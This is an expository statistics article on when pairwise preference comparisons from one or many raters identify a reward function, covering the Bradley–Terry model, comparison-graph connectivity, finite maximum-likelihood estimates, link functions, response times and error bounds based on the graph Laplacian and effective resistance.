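# Identifying reward functions from pairwise preferences given by several raters

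## What does it mean to recover a reward function from comparisons?

Reward learning means inferring a reward function from human judgements. A reward function assigns each item in a set a number for how good it is. The items may be answers to a prompt, stretches of a robot's behaviour or images. Most commonly, a rater (many papers write annotator or labeller) sees two items and picks the better one. Most people find this easier than writing an ideal answer or scoring answers on a consistent scale. Engineers fit a reward function to many such choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they then train a language model to produce answers that score highly under the fitted function.

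*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, illustrates the raw data with an entry from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements on the answers of several language models. Asked who the president of South Africa was, one model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The rater preferred the Ramaphosa answer. As a pairwise comparison, the entry includes the question, the two answers and the rater's choice, but not how much better the preferred answer was.

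Preference datasets usually pool the choices of many people, and two reasonable raters may disagree, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. RLHF methods nevertheless assume a single reward function behind all the choices, an assumption that *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) questions. It is therefore unclear whether the comparisons determine the reward function or whether several quite different functions would fit them equally well.

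### The Bradley–Terry model

Getting from choices to rewards takes an assumption about how the one depends on the other. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. They had rediscovered it: according to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Ernst Zermelo had already described it in 1928, in work on chess. Write r(i) for the reward of item i. The probability that a rater prefers i to j is then

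P(i over j) = σ(r(i) − r(j)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is the logistic function, which equals 0.5 when the two rewards are equal and rises towards 1 as the difference grows. Suppose four answers to one prompt, A, B, C and D, have rewards 3, 2, 1 and 0. A rater prefers A to B with probability 0.731, A to C with probability 0.881 and A to D with probability 0.953. Although A has a higher reward than B, the rater still picks B over A about 27 times in 100.

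The formula can also be inverted to get reward differences from choice probabilities. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), and under the Bradley–Terry model the log-odds of a choice equal the reward difference. For A against B, log(0.731/0.269) is 1, which is 3 − 2. Log-odds therefore add up along a chain. A's reward is 1 higher than B's and B's is 1 higher than C's, so A's must be 2 higher than C's, and we can calculate that A is chosen over C with probability 0.881 without asking anyone to compare them. Hamilton and colleagues retrace a 1955 argument by the statistician I. J. Good, who derived the whole model from this additive property.

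A link function turns a reward difference into a choice probability, and the logistic function is one example. The older Thurstone–Mosteller model uses the cumulative normal distribution instead. With that link, a probability of 0.731 corresponds to a reward difference of 0.616, and doubling the difference gives a probability of 0.891. With the logistic link, doubling the difference that corresponds to 0.731 gives 0.881. Hamilton and colleagues remark that the fitted models are usually very similar in practice, but the size of a reward difference is meaningful only relative to the chosen link function.

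### Rewards that no comparison can tell apart

The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding the same number to every reward doesn't change a rater's choice probabilities. Doubling the rewards doubles those differences, which changes every probability.

| Rewards of A, B, C, D | A over B | A over C | A over D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.953 |
| 103, 102, 101, 100 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.953 |
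| 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.953 |
| 6, 4, 2, 0 | 0.881 | 0.982 | 0.998 |

No number of comparisons could distinguish the first three rows. The same is true of trained reward models. In a simulation in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023), a reward model fitted to an artificial annotator's choices reproduced the shape of that annotator's preferences, but the two curves differed by a constant.

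Statisticians deal with the shift by convention. The two usual conventions, described by Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022) in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, are to set the reward of one reference item to zero (as the first row does with D) or to require all rewards to sum to zero (as in the third row). A condition on a difference between rewards would not remove the shift, because it stays true when all the rewards move together. Neither convention adds any knowledge about the items, so a reward learned from comparisons can be unique only up to changes that the data cannot show.

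Whether this remaining ambiguity does any harm depends on how the reward function is used. RLHF looks for the language model that maximizes expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Adding 100 to every reward adds 100 to that total for every candidate model, so the best candidate stays the best. But the ambiguity would be a problem for an operator who wanted to withhold any answer with a reward below zero, because the comparisons don't determine where zero falls. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) states the general rule that ambiguity is harmless when all the reward functions compatible with the data lead to the same result in the application.

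### Identification

The exact probabilities of the observable data identify a quantity if they are compatible with only one value of it. Identification therefore concerns what would remain uncertain even if the noise had averaged out completely.

Skalse and colleagues treat a data source as a function f that takes a reward function and returns the unlimited data it would generate. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are indistinguishable if f(R₁) = f(R₂). Indistinguishable reward functions form a group, and even a perfect learning algorithm can determine only which group contains the true reward function. The data source therefore determines the reward "up to" the transformations that turn one member of a group into another. For Bradley–Terry comparisons of all pairs among our four answers, the only such transformations are the shifts in the table above.

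Inferring a reward function from comparisons can be split into two steps. The first is to find the choice probabilities for the pairs that raters compared, which unlimited comparisons would reveal. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, treat these probabilities as the basic information in comparison data, whatever process produced them. The second step is to infer rewards from the probabilities. This requires a model, so whether identification fails at this step depends on the model as much as on the data. For example, the model in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each response a mean reward and a standard deviation, and comparisons alone cannot uniquely determine this pair of functions. They can be uniquely determined if one also knows, for each response, the probability that its reward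 exceeds each of two set thresholds.

Noise in the raters' choices helps to recover the reward function. If raters always picked the better answer, comparing A and B any number of times would show only that r(A) is larger than r(B). Skalse and colleagues prove, for comparisons of trajectories (records of an agent's successive states and actions), that choices with logistic noise carry information about the size of reward differences, while noiseless choices carry information only about their order. They add that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, which is a weakness when the raters are human.

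Definitions differ in how much data they assume. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), a preference model is identifiable if an infinite, exhaustive dataset would be enough to infer a reward function with the same optimal behaviour as the true one. In practice, raters compare only a small fraction of the possible pairs, and each rater usually compares a smaller fraction still. For a given dataset, it is more useful to ask what we could infer about the reward function if we knew the exact preference probabilities for the pairs it contains.

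### Precision is a separate matter

Suppose the true difference in reward between A and B is 1, and raters compare them 20 times. The standard error of the estimated difference is then about 0.50, so an estimate of 0.5 or 1.5 would be unsurprising. After 2,000 comparisons, the standard error is about 0.05. The difference is identified in both cases, and the extra labels make the estimate more precise. If a difference is not identified, more labels of the same kind do not help determine it. With several items, precision also depends on how well the comparisons link them, which Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, measure partly by an eigenvalue of a matrix called the Laplacian.

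People can also make the opposite mistake and take an accurate prediction as proof of identification. Researchers in causal inference draw the same line between identification and estimation, and *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) notes that a prediction may happen to be close to the truth even where nobody has established identification. The same could be true of a reward model that scores well on a handful of test items.

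### The comparison graph and finite estimates

In a comparison graph, each item is a node, and an edge joins two items if somebody compared them. A component consists of all the items that can be reached from one another through chains of comparisons. If raters compare only A with B and C with D, the graph has two components, and a single comparison of B with C would merge them. As long as two items remain in different components, "no amount of data" can settle their ranking, as *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2021) puts it.

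The comparison graph shows which items were compared but not which won. The directed graph of wins has an arrow from one item to another if the first beat the second at least once. It is strongly connected if every item can be reached from every other by following the arrows. Suppose raters compare each pair among A, B and C once. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the arrows form a cycle, so the graph is strongly connected. If A beats C instead, no arrow leaves C, so the graph is not strongly connected, even though the comparison graph is the same.

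This second graph determines whether the standard estimate exists. Maximum likelihood chooses the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose A beats B in all five of their comparisons. The probability of this result is 0.21 with a reward difference of 1, 0.78 with a difference of 3, and 0.9998 with a difference of 10. It keeps rising as the difference grows, so no finite difference maximizes it. L. R. Ford proved in 1957 that, once a convention fixes the shift, a finite and unique maximum-likelihood estimate exists exactly when the graph of wins is strongly connected.

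Wu and colleagues identify two ways Ford's condition can fail: raters never compared one group of items with the rest, or they did and the group never won. Only the first is a failure of identification, since the second happens by chance in small samples. When the true probability is 0.731, five comparisons of A and B are unanimous in about 21 of 100 datasets, and twenty are unanimous in about 2 of 1,000. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) gives the general version. If the comparison graph is connected and every compared pair has produced both outcomes, the graph of wins is strongly connected. The chance of seeing both outcomes for every compared pair tends to 1 as the number of comparisons per pair grows.

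A finite set of fitted rewards does not prove that the data identify them. Bong and Rinaldo point out that an estimate always exists if the rewards are restricted to a bounded range, even when the unrestricted estimate does not. A neural network trained for a fixed number of steps will also return a number for every item, including items in separate components. An unrestricted estimate that is finite and unique is better evidence, but only within the fitted model. Such an estimate can exist even when the model fits a single reward to raters whose rewards differ.

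### Four cases and a running example

The formula so far does not include the rater. With several raters, whether rewards can be identified depends on what the raters have in common and on whether each label records who gave it, by name or code number. Here, r(k, i) denotes the reward that rater k gives to item i.

| Case | Probability of choosing i over j |
|---|---|
| One shared reward | σ(r(i) − r(j)) for every rater |
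| One shared reward, differing reliability | σ(β(k) × (r(i) − r(j))) for rater k |
| Different rewards, named raters | σ(r(k, i) − r(k, j)) for rater k |
| Different rewards, anonymous labels | an average of σ(r(k, i) − r(k, j)) over the raters who judged the pair |

When the raters share one reward, it makes no difference who supplied a label. Each rater's reliability, β(k), measures how closely their choices follow the shared reward. At zero, the rater picks either item with equal probability, and at high values the rater almost always picks the better one. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) places a factor β inside the logistic function in the same way, to represent the annotators' ability.

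When raters have different rewards, there is one reward function to recover per rater. Named labels show the choice probability in each cell, meaning each combination of a rater and a pair that the rater compared. Anonymous labels don't record which comparisons came from the same rater, so they show only the average of the cells for each pair, weighted by how many of the labels each rater supplied. The datasets in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) have anonymous labels. Each entry consists of two responses and the outcome of their comparison by a randomly drawn user.

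Answers A, B, C and D again have rewards 3, 2, 1 and 0. Three raters each compare only one pair. Rater 1 compares A and B, rater 2 compares C and D, and rater 3 compares B and C. Each rater repeats the comparison so many times that the choice probability is known exactly, and each prefers the alphabetically earlier answer with probability 0.731. An analyst sees these three probabilities but not the rewards, and the conclusions the analyst can draw from them depend on which of the four cases applies.

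## Why must the comparison graph be connected?

In the simplest of the four cases, all raters share one reward function and one noise level, so the probability that any rater chooses i over j is σ(r(i) − r(j)). Suppose we know this probability exactly for every pair the raters compared. Then the rewards are identified, up to adding the same constant to all of them, if and only if the comparison graph is connected.

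### The proof

Each edge of the comparison graph gives the difference between two items' rewards, which equals the log-odds of choosing one over the other. These differences add up along any path, so setting one item's reward to zero determines the rewards of all other items in its connected component.

No chain of comparisons connects items in different components of the graph. We can add a different constant to the rewards in each component without changing any observable probability. The two items in a compared pair always belong to the same component, so the difference between their rewards stays the same.

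If two reward functions fit the same probabilities, they agree on the difference in reward along every edge, and so along every chain of edges. Within a component, they can therefore differ only by a constant, so a graph with c components leaves exactly c free constants. One of these doesn't matter, because adding the same constant to every component leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The other c − 1 determine the reward differences between components, and changing them changes the probabilities of comparisons between components, which nobody has made yet.

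A graph of n items needs at least n − 1 edges to be connected. For 100 items, 99 well-chosen pairs out of 4,950 are enough. Any further pair closes a cycle, and its log-odds must be consistent with those of the other pairs. Extra pairs help check the model and make estimates more precise, but identification doesn't require them.

Pukdee and colleagues show that if the Bradley–Terry model is correct, minimizing the usual reward-model training loss on unlimited data recovers the true choice probabilities for essentially all pairs that occur in the data. Their guarantee does not cover pairs that never occur. When each item has its own reward, chains of comparisons extend the guarantee to those pairs.

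### The running example without rater 3

Without rater 3, who compared B with C, the graph has two components, {A, B} and {C, D}. The analyst can still work out that A's reward is 1 higher than B's and that C's is 1 higher than D's. But many reward functions have these two differences:

| Rewards of A, B, C, D | A over B | C over D | B over C | A over D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.953 |
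| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.731 |
| −2, −3, 1, 0 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.018 | 0.119 |

All three rows fit the choices of raters 1 and 2 perfectly. A is the best answer in the top row, A and C tie in the middle row, and C is best in the bottom row.

Rater 3 prefers B to C with probability 0.731, so B's reward is 1 higher than C's, and only the top row fits. The differences along the chain from A to D add up to 3, so the analyst can predict that a rater would choose A over D with probability 0.953. Comparing either A or B with either C or D would also have connected the graph. For example, if rater 3 had compared A with D, the log-odds of 0.953 would have given the difference of 3, and subtracting the two known differences would have shown that B's reward is 1 higher than C's.

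Real datasets can have the same gap. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dataset in which raters compare poems with poems and code with code, but never a poem with code. Such data cannot support a claim that a given poem has a higher reward than a given program.

### Why only the pooled graph matters

Each of the three raters judged only one pair of the four items, so no single rater's comparison graph is connected. The rewards are still identified, because the proof only requires the pooled graph to be connected. The pooled graph has an edge between two items if at least one rater compared them.

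Labels from different raters can be pooled because the choice probabilities do not depend on the rater. Deleting the raters' names would lose no information, and identification does not depend on whether one person supplied most of the labels or a thousand people supplied a few each.

This is fortunate, since a typical rater sees only a small part of a large dataset. In MultiPref, a dataset of preferences between language-model responses that Kaufmann and colleagues use, 227 people annotated 10,461 pairs, with four annotations per pair. Each person annotated about 184 pairs on average, less than 2% of the total.

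But pooling assumes that the raters share the same reward and noise level. If rater 3 was less careful than the others, their preference of 0.731 would imply a larger reward difference than the same preference from a careful rater, and A's true lead over D would be greater than 3. The mistake would be undetectable from the example's data because no two raters judged the same pair and the graph has no cycle.

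### When is the maximum-likelihood estimate finite?

The proof takes the log-odds of each probability, so every probability must lie strictly between 0 and 1. The Bradley–Terry model with finite rewards guarantees this. If raters chose B over C with certainty, the log-odds would be infinite, and the distance between {A, B} and {C, D} would remain unknown even though the graph is connected.

A finite maximum-likelihood estimate requires more than a connected comparison graph, because an item can win every comparison by chance. Ford's condition is that the graph of observed wins is strongly connected. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, gives an equivalent condition that, however the items are divided into two non-empty groups, some item in each group beats an item in the other at least once.

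| Condition | What must hold for every division into two groups |
|---|---|
| The comparison graph is connected | Raters compared some item in one group with some item in the other |
| The graph of wins is strongly connected | Each group has an item that beat an item in the other group at least once |

The partition form of Ford's condition is equivalent to the one with arrows. If no path of arrows leads from i to j, we can put i and all the items reachable from it in one group and the rest, including j, in the other. No item in i's group has ever beaten an item outside it, so this division violates the partition form.

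Hunter proves that, with one reward fixed at zero, the log-likelihood is strictly concave if and only if the comparison graph is connected. A strictly concave function has at most one maximum, but it may have none. For example, −e^(−x) keeps rising towards zero as x increases, without ever reaching it. Ford's condition rules this out by excluding cases where one group wins every comparison with the other. In such a case, raising all the winning group's rewards by the same amount would make those wins more probable without changing the probability of any other result, so no finite set of rewards would maximise the likelihood.

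A connected dataset can also have this problem. In one example, raters compare A with B, B with C, and C with D, ten times each. A wins all ten of its comparisons, B beats C seven times, and C beats D seven times. The estimated reward differences between B and C and between C and D are both log(7/3), or about 0.85. But no item has beaten A, so the likelihood keeps rising as A's reward grows.

Software will usually still return a finite number, but that number depends on when the program stops. Gradient ascent on the difference between A and B, starting from zero with a step size of 0.1, reaches about 4.6 after 100 steps, 6.9 after 1,000 and 9.2 after 10,000.

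Hunter ran into the problem when he analysed the results of the 2002 NASCAR season with an extension of the Bradley–Terry model to rankings of many competitors. Four of the 87 drivers finished last in every race they entered, so he had to remove them before he could fit the model to the remaining 83. He also warns against treating the standard errors from such a fit as estimates of the true standard deviation, because there is a positive probability that a competitor wins or loses every contest, which would make that competitor's estimate infinite.

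Ordinary connectedness is enough to identify rewards up to a shift. It is easy to confuse with strong connectedness, which is a condition on the sample. Kaufmann and colleagues, for example, cite strong connectedness as the condition for identifying rewards up to a shift.

The difference matters for reward models because each pair in an RLHF dataset often has only one label. If two responses appear only in a single comparison with each other, one has only wins and the other only losses. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that fitting such labels without regularization could push the reward differences towards infinity. They attribute the finite values we see in practice partly to the smoothness of neural networks, which tend to assign similar rewards to similar responses.

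### What a prior or penalty contributes

Engineers often add a penalty on large rewards, which also keeps the estimates finite. In Bayesian terms, the penalty corresponds to a prior over rewards. Whether the penalty helps depends on why there was no estimate without it.

In the earlier example, where A beats B ten times out of ten, a normal prior on the reward difference with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 makes the most probable difference 1.63. With a standard deviation of 3, it is 3.28. Because the difference is identified, the prior's influence fades as labels accumulate. After 10,000 comparisons, of which A wins 73.1%, both priors give 1.00.

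Without rater 3, the graph has two components. Many reward functions fit the remaining data, and a slight penalty on the sum of squared rewards selects the one that assigns 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5 to A, B, C and D. These rewards are finite and unique, but they imply that raters would choose C over B with probability 0.731, when they actually choose B over C with that probability. No number of further labels from raters 1 and 2 would correct this mistake.

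A full Bayesian analysis shows this lack of information. Suppose the four rewards have independent normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average reward of A and B minus the average reward of C and D then has a standard deviation of 1 before any data are collected. It has the same standard deviation after unlimited comparisons of A with B and C with D, because those comparisons give information only about differences within each pair. If the prior had placed A and B five points higher, the posterior would also place them five points higher. An analyst who suspects that a reward difference is unidentified can therefore change the prior and check whether the estimate changes too, no matter how large the dataset is.

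### What survives if the link function is unknown?

So far we have assumed the analyst knows that the link function is logistic. Suppose instead that the analyst knows only that the same link function applies to every pair, increases with the reward difference, and equals 0.5 when the difference is zero. Economists call this kind of noise Fechnerian, after the psychologist Gustav Fechner.

In the running example, the probabilities for A over B, B over C and C over D are all greater than 0.5, so the order is still A, B, C, D. The three probabilities are also equal, so the rewards must be evenly spaced whatever the link function. But the probability of choosing A over D is no longer determined, because it depends on the link function. It is 0.953 with the logistic link, 0.968 with the cumulative normal link, and 0.886 with a link based on the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution.

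In other connected graphs, even the order can depend on the link. Keep the probabilities of 0.731 for A over B and B over C, but suppose that raters choose D over C with probability 0.886. A's reward then exceeds C's by twice the difference that gives 0.731, while D's exceeds C's by the difference that gives 0.886. With the logistic link, twice the first difference gives a probability of 0.881, so D is better than A. With the normal link, it gives 0.891, so A is better than D. Both links fit all three probabilities exactly.

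The order of two items, X and Y, does not depend on the exact link function if raters compared both with the same third item, Z. If they choose Z over X less often than they choose Z over Y, X must be better than Y under any increasing link common to both comparisons. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) studies the case without this assumption and notes that preferences cannot be inferred from noisy choices without some assumption about the distribution of the noise.

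Suppose a rater's feelings about A and B vary from one occasion to the next. A seems better by 1 point on 73.1% of occasions, and B seems better by 5 points on the other 26.9%. The rater chooses A nearly three times as often as B, so an analyst who assumed symmetric noise would rank A first, even though B is better by about 0.6 points on average.

The problem has affected research on choices under risk. In the 2018 working-paper version, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite a study by Buschena and Zilberman (2000) that analysed the same choices under two assumptions about noise. When the analysis assumed the same amount of noise in every choice, the data favoured alternatives to expected utility theory. When it allowed the amount of noise to vary, no alternative improved on expected utility theory.

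### What response times can add

People tend to decide faster when one option is much better than the other. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use this tendency to learn about the noise. They assume that response time gets shorter as the momentary difference between two options grows, in either direction, but they do not need to know the exact relationship.

Let p be the probability of choosing A over B. Let F_A(t) be the share of the choices of A that take at most t seconds, and F_B(t) the same share for B. If p is greater than 0.5 and

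(1 − p) × F_B(t) ≤ p × F_A(t) for every t,

then A is at least as good as B on average, whatever the distribution of the noise. In words, whichever time limit we pick, raters must have chosen A within it at least as often as they chose B. The rater with the lopsided feelings fails this test. That rater chooses B only when B seems better by 5 points, so all the choices of B are fast, and a short enough time limit would include only choices of B. The analyst would correctly refrain from concluding that A is better.

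Suppose raters compared Z with X and Z with Y, and chose Z more than half the time in both cases. Under the stronger assumption that the noise is symmetric, response times can reveal which of X and Y is better even though nobody compared them. The statistic to use for each comparison is the (1 − p)/p quantile of the response times for choices of Z, where p is the fraction of the time raters chose Z. For p = 0.731, this is about the 37th percentile. Means and medians do not work in general. If the noise is also Fechnerian, a formula gives the exact probability of choosing X over Y without specifying the link function.

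If response times depend only on the reward differences between compared items, they cannot connect separate components, because adding a constant to every reward in one component leaves those differences unchanged. Kaufmann and colleagues reach the same conclusion about their method, ResponseRank. Like the Bradley–Terry model, it cannot ground comparisons across unconnected domains, though they think the extra signal may help when data are limited.

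ResponseRank trains a reward model on both choices and a signal of how strong each preference was. When that signal is response time, it groups the comparisons by rater, because some people are faster than others, and ranks each group from fastest to slowest. Training then favours reward functions that agree with the raters' choices and assign larger reward differences to the faster choices. A group with a single comparison contributes the usual Bradley–Terry loss. Knowing who made each comparison is therefore useful even if all the raters share one reward function, because it lets the analyst compare response times within a person.

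In simulations where response times depended on reward differences, ResponseRank matched the performance of a Bradley–Terry model with only 61 to 83% of the data. In one simulation with noisy choices and groups that differed in speed, it predicted 80.8% of held-out preferences correctly, compared with 76.9% for the Bradley–Terry model. Its accuracy fell to 71.0% when the researchers ranked comparisons from all groups together.

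The results on human data were less encouraging. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref and tested them on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. Each score below is an average over 30 training runs.

| Information about the strength of preferences | Score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6 |
| Response times | 47.2 |
| Random rankings | 47.7 |
| Strength stated by the annotator | 53.2 |
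| Agreement among four annotators | 55.6 |

Response times did no better than random rankings. The researchers suggest that the timings poorly reflected how difficult the choice was, because annotators were also rating the strength of their preferences, judging the responses in several categories and writing justifications. A dataset that timed only the choice would be a fairer test.

Agreement among annotators helped, but at least part of the improvement may come from having more labels. The Bradley–Terry model was trained on one randomly chosen annotation for each pair, while the agreement score used all four. If the annotators share a reward function and a noise level, their four votes give a rough estimate of the choice probability for that pair.

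## How well connected must the graph be for usable estimates?

A connected comparison graph identifies every reward difference, but because real datasets have a limited number of labels, some differences may remain almost unknown. Suppose we have 4,950 labels for 100 items of similar quality. If raters compare the items along a single chain, the estimated difference between the two ends has a standard error of about 2.8. If they compare every pair once, the standard error is about 0.28. An error of 2.8 would make one of two equally good items appear to win 94% of the time, compared with 57% for an error of 0.28.

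### The Laplacian and algebraic connectivity

The weighted Laplacian, L, is a matrix with a row and a column for each item. Each diagonal entry is the number of labels that involve the item, and each off-diagonal entry is minus the number of labels for that pair. With one label each for A–B, B–C and C–D, the running example gives:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
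| C | 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Let v be a list of errors, one for each item's estimated reward. Multiplying out gives

vᵀLv = (v(A) − v(B))² + (v(B) − v(C))² + (v(C) − v(D))²,

with one term per label. If this sum is small, the errors hardly change the differences that raters judged, so the labels do little to correct them.

The algebraic connectivity, λ₂, is the second-smallest eigenvalue of L. The smallest is always zero, because adding the same constant to every reward changes no difference. λ₂ is also the smallest value the sum can take when the errors add up to zero and their squares add up to 1. For the chain above, λ₂ is 0.59. Without the B–C label it drops to zero, because errors of 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5 leave both remaining differences unchanged. Adding an A–D label instead would turn the chain into a cycle and raise λ₂ to 2.

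### Effective resistance and the error of a reward difference

Suppose raters compare one pair w times and choose the first item with probability p. The variance of the estimated log-odds is then about 1/(w × p(1 − p)), which is 4/w when p is 1/2.

Along a chain of pairs, these variances add up. If two separate routes connect the same items, the best estimate weights each route by the inverse of its variance, and the inverse variances add up. Electrical resistors follow the same two rules, in series and in parallel. We can therefore treat a pair with w labels as a resistor of 1/w ohms and calculate the resistance of the whole circuit between items i and j. This is their effective resistance:

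Ω(i, j) = (e_i − e_j)ᵀ L† (e_i − e_j).

Here e_i is a vector with a 1 for item i and zeros elsewhere, and L† is the pseudoinverse of L, used because L has a zero eigenvalue and therefore no inverse. When all the choice probabilities are near 1/2, the variance of the estimated reward difference is about 4 times the resistance Ω(i, j). In the chain A–B–C–D, the resistance between A and D is 3, and adding one label that compares A and D directly lowers it to 0.75.

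The factor of four is the best case. In the Fisher information matrix that Bong and Rinaldo use, each label has weight p(1 − p), which falls as the two items become less evenly matched. The factor rises to 5.1 if every compared pair has a reward difference of 1, and to 22 if every difference is 3.

Every resistance Ω(i, j) is at most 2/λ₂, where λ₂ is the graph's algebraic connectivity. For a particular pair, this bound can be far above the actual resistance.

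### One budget, four graphs

On the path, each of the 99 pairs gets 50 labels and so has a resistance of 1/50. The resistance between the ends is 99/50 = 1.98, the variance is 4 × 1.98 = 7.92, and the standard error is √7.92 = 2.81.

If we divide the items into two groups of 50, and raters compare every pair within each group but only one pair across the groups (the bridge), there are 2 × 1,225 + 1 = 2,451 pairs, with about 2.02 labels each. With one label per pair, two items in the same group would be connected by a direct route of resistance 1 and 48 routes through a third item, each of resistance 2. The inverses add up to 1 + 48/2 = 25, so the resistance between the two items is 1/25 = 0.04. (By symmetry, no current flows between the intermediate items, so we can ignore longer routes.) The two items farthest apart are in different groups, and neither is on the bridge. The resistance between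 them is 0.04 + 1 + 0.04 = 1.08, or 0.535 after dividing by the 2.02 labels per pair. The variance is four times that, 2.14, and the standard error is 1.46.

When raters compare each of the 4,950 pairs once, any two items are connected by a direct route with resistance 1 and by 98 routes through a third item, each with resistance 2. The inverses of these resistances add up to 1 + 98/2 = 50, so the resistance between the two items is 1/50 = 0.02. The variance is then 0.08 and the standard error is 0.28.

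The table adds a star, in which raters compare one central item with each of the others.

| Graph | Pairs | Labels per pair | λ₂ | Largest resistance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 99 | 50 | 0.049 | 1.98 | 2.8 |
| Two groups, one bridge | 2,451 | about 2 | 0.078 | 0.53 | 1.5 |
| Star | 99 | 50 | 50 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| All pairs | 4,950 | 1 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.28 |

The path would need 99 times as many labels, or about 490,000, to match the precision of the last row. The star has as few pairs as the path, but every item is within two steps of every other. But every label involves the central item, so if that item were better than the rest by 3 points, the factor of 22 would apply and the standard error would be 0.94.

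The two-group figure somewhat understates the error. The bridge has only two labels, and if its items are equally good, both labels favour the same item half the time. When they do, no finite maximum-likelihood estimate exists. Raising the bridge's share to 330 of the 4,950 labels and spreading the rest within the groups would reduce the standard error to 0.43.

### Compared pairs look equally good in every graph

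Testing the fitted rewards on more comparisons of the same pairs would not expose the problem. On the path, each compared pair has a resistance of 1/50, and the estimated difference in reward has a standard error of 0.28, the same as when raters compare all pairs. For any connected graph with n items and m labels, the variance of this difference averaged over the labels is 4(n − 1)/m, which here is 4 × 99/4,950 = 0.08.

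Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues prove a more general version in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015). For the maximum-likelihood estimate, the average squared error over the differences between compared items is at most a constant times n/m, regardless of the graph's shape. The shape matters only for comparisons missing from the dataset, which reward models often have to make.

### Bounds on the total error

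For the total squared error over all the items' rewards, the shape of the graph does matter. Shah and colleagues assume that:

- the comparisons are independent, and the analyst chose the pairs before seeing any results;
- the graph is connected;
- the link function and the noise level are known;
- the rewards sum to zero, and none is further from zero than a known limit B.

They then prove that the maximum-likelihood estimate, restricted to rewards within the limit B, has an expected total squared error of at most C × n/λ₂. They also prove that, once m is large enough, no method can guarantee an expected error below c × n²/m, even with the best possible graph. C and c depend on B but not on the number of items or labels. If B can be arbitrarily large, the worst-case error has no upper bound, because probabilities very close to 0 or 1 are hard to estimate.

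The eigenvalues of L sum to 2m, so λ₂ cannot exceed 2m/(n − 1). A graph that comes within a constant factor of this maximum achieves the best possible rate, n²/m. Complete graphs, stars and expanders (sparse graphs with no bottlenecks) all do so. For paths, cycles and two groups joined by one edge, the bounds place the worst-case error between n³/m and n⁴/m.

Shah and colleagues conjecture that the true rate follows the sum of the inverse non-zero eigenvalues, which gives n³/m for a path. Our example fits this conjecture, with four times that sum equal to 133 for the path and 4.0 for all pairs.

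*Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama, 2019) bounds the estimation error directly in terms of effective resistance. It assumes that every compared pair gets the same large number of labels, k, and that the gap between the best and worst rewards is bounded. The method sets each reward difference to the observed log-odds and solves the resulting equations by least squares. The relative error of the exponentiated rewards shrinks in proportion to √(Ω/k), where Ω is the largest or the average resistance. The paper also proves that no method can do much better.

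For two dense groups at the ends of a long chain, an earlier eigenvalue bound grows as n to the power 3.5, while the new resistance bound grows as √n. Resistance is therefore the better guide to the error of a particular difference, while λ₂ gives an upper bound on the error for the whole set. In the simulations, the error fell as 1/√k, as predicted, even when k was too small for the proof to apply.

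Shah and colleagues also tested how the choice of graph affects estimates from people's comparisons. They recruited 140 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk for each of three tasks: judging the areas of circles, people's ages from photographs, and distances between cities. Each worker received comparisons from one of five graphs, and they fitted the model to the answers of five randomly chosen workers at a time. The complete graph generally gave the smallest errors and the path gave the largest, although real workers may not follow the model exactly.

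### Will a finite estimate exist?

Ford's condition for a finite estimate depends on which items won, so we can check it only after collecting the labels. Bong and Rinaldo give a condition that we can check beforehand for assumed rewards. Let J be the Laplacian of the comparison graph with each label weighted by p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one item beats the other under those rewards. If λ₂(J), its second-smallest eigenvalue, is at least 2 log n for n items, the probability that no finite estimate exists is at most 2/√n. This result requires a connected graph and comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model, but it doesn't require a known bound on the rewards.

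For 100 items, λ₂(J) must be at least 9.2, and the probability of failure is then at most 20%. When all the items are equally good, J = L/4, so λ₂(J) is 25 for the graph of all pairs and 12.5 for the star. Both meet the threshold. The path (0.012) and the two groups (0.019) fall below it.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. On the path, the estimate is finite if each of the 99 pairs has produced both outcomes. With 50 labels per pair, the probability that all the labels agree for any pair is less than one in a trillion. The two groups, however, may not have a finite estimate, because the bridge has only two labels and both could agree.

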